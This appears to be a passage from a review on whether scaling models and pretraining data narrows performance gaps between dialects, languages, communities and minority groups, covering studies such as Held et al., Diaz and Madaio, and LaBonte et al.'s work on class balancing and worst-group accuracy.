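A gap that widens in relative terms can still shrink in absolute terms. Suppose the loss on US English falls from 1.00 to 0.80, while the ratio of another variety's loss to the US English loss rises from 1.05 to 1.06. The other variety's loss falls from 1.05 to about 0.85, and the difference shrinks slightly, from 0.050 to 0.048. Anyone who reports that scale widens or closes a gap should therefore say whether they mean the relative or the absolute gap.

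The order of the groups can also change with model size. In one collection of text, the smallest models did worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but the largest models did the reverse. A developer who used a small model to identify the worst group might collect data for the wrong one.

Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed as models grew. With one collection of pretraining text, the loss on humanities questions was 29% worse than on science and engineering questions for the smallest models, and within 5% for the largest. With another collection, the gap shrank only from 21% to 12%, so the choice of text still mattered.

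Held and colleagues tested the effects of data and model size separately, first giving a small model more text and then giving larger models the same amount of text. More text improved performance on all the varieties but left the relative gaps between them almost unchanged. The changes in the table came from increasing model size. The first result resembles the early scaling laws, in which loss on unfamiliar kinds of text fell in parallel with loss on familiar ones.

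*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, uses this finding to argue that data may not be the main cause of such disparities.

The review relies heavily on one comparison. The model that received more text had only 40 million parameters, so it may have been too small to learn what distinguishes the rarer varieties. Larger models also seem to improve more on varieties with more training text. Across ten varieties, the gain from model size had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online, though that number is only a rough measure of how much text each variety contributed to training.

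In other cases, larger models reduce the conflict between groups. *MetaCLIP 2*, which trained CLIP models on 5 billion image-text pairs from around the world, found that adding non-English data lowered performance in English for models up to a certain size. The drop disappeared in the largest model, because smaller models have too little capacity to learn all the languages well.

Comparisons of finished models give mixed results too. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) tested several families of open models in several languages as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Larger models were generally more accurate. The spread in accuracy between languages shrank with model size in two families (GPT-OSS and the Qwen3 models that use only part of their network at a time) and grew in three others (Qwen2.5, xLAM-2 and the standard Qwen3 models). A larger spread can still be an improvement, because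 a model that fails in every language has almost no spread.

These families differ in their data, design and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Held and colleagues studied only pretraining and left the effect of post-training to later work. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's size or the amount of its pretraining data how evenly the finished product will perform, and has to test it on each group.

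### When communities disagree about what is good

All these measurements assume that everyone agrees on what a good answer is. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, question that assumption. Their argument has four steps:

1. A measure of performance depends on whose data and judgments went into it.
2. Larger datasets include more communities.
3. Communities can have incompatible standards of quality.
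4. The risk that a single measure misrepresents some community therefore grows with the size of the dataset.

A model can score lower on one group because the groups disagree about the correct labels. Suppose two communities label comments as toxic or acceptable and disagree about 20% of them. A model that reproduces the larger community's labels perfectly scores 100% by that community's standard and 80% by the other's. If the training labels mix the two, more data only makes the model predict the majority's answer more reliably. The remaining 20% error reflects a consistent disagreement between the communities, though it looks like random noise on a learning curve.

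Diaz and Madaio cite research in which annotators from different demographic groups disagreed substantially about what counts as hate speech, which matters for benchmarks such as CivilComments. They also cite work in India, where fairness depends on divisions such as caste that Western measures usually leave out.

The third step is the strongest and the fourth is the weakest. A larger dataset may reveal more disagreement, but the communities existed before anyone sampled them. A developer who trains a model on data from one community and releases it to ten communities faces the same conflict and is less likely to notice it. Much of the evidence that Diaz and Madaio cite for harm from scale also concerns larger models rather than larger datasets. One exception is a finding by Birhane and colleagues that models trained on a larger version of LAION were more likely to label Black people's faces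 as criminal.

The best reply is that more data from more communities lets a model learn several standards. In the example, a model could score 100% with both communities if its input identified which one it was serving. This approach requires a record of who gave each label, and it doesn't settle which standard should apply on a forum that both communities use. Diaz and Madaio don't answer that question either.

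They also suggest measuring scaling laws separately for different communities, which is close to what Held and colleagues later did for varieties of English. Held and colleagues found improvement in every variety, which is evidence against the broader worry that models may stop getting better for some communities as the models grow. But they used the same measure for every variety, so their results don't address conflicting standards.

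### Larger pretrained models still need the right balancing

Adapting a pretrained model to a task introduces a new dataset with its own shortcuts. Even with the two large radiology models that Alloula and colleagues tested, balancing scanner types in the data used to train the last layer raised accuracy.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied how the size of a pretrained model interacts with the choice of class-balancing method. They adapted image and language models with about 3 million to 100 million parameters to Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They trained for a long time without early stopping to see the full effect of memorization.

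With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, most severely on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in either case, so a developer who tracked only the average would not have seen that the worst group was not improving.

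Which kind of balancing worked poorly depended on the dataset. On CelebA and CivilComments, class reweighting worked at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the models memorized the smallest group. Over the equivalent of 20 passes through CelebA, balanced sampling would show each picture of a blond person about 67 times and each other picture about 12 times.

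Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. The larger class in Waterbirds is landbirds, which includes a small group pictured on water. Cutting the landbird class to the size of the waterbird class reduces that group from 184 pictures to about 56. This gives some support to Idrissi and colleagues' suspicion that class subsampling can discard most of a small group, although this group is only the second smallest.

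The researchers therefore tried a compromise. They discarded examples from the larger class until it was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then used balanced sampling to correct the remaining imbalance. This gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while full subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). On all three datasets, worst-class accuracy and worst-group accuracy selected the same method.

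The collapse is avoidable. Class reweighting worked well on CelebA when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it with group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent it. The benefit of size also varied with model type. In an older family of image networks, balancing raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA at every size, but larger networks gained no more than smaller ones.

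They also looked for why gaps remain after balancing. Within each class, the minority group's representations were nearly always more spread out than the majority's, measured along the direction in which each group varied most. Examples from a more spread-out group are more likely to cross the boundary between classes. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the greatest difference in spread also had the largest gap in accuracy. Guessing would have matched in five or six runs, and the 12 runs covered only four datasets, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

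The study varied the size of the models but not their pretraining data. The main image models were all pretrained on the same ImageNet images, and the language models on the same books and Wikipedia articles. The results therefore show that a larger model can help a weak group, but not whether more pretraining data would. The researchers don't expect their methods to work when the training set has no minority examples at all.

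A developer can test on the task itself whether model size or pretraining data helps. To test size, the developer can adapt a small and a large model from the same family, each with and without class balancing. To test pretraining data, the developer can compare two models of similar size and design that were pretrained on different data. Both times, the developer should record the worst group's accuracy as well as the gap between it and the other groups, since many of the models in these studies improved on a group without narrowing the gap.
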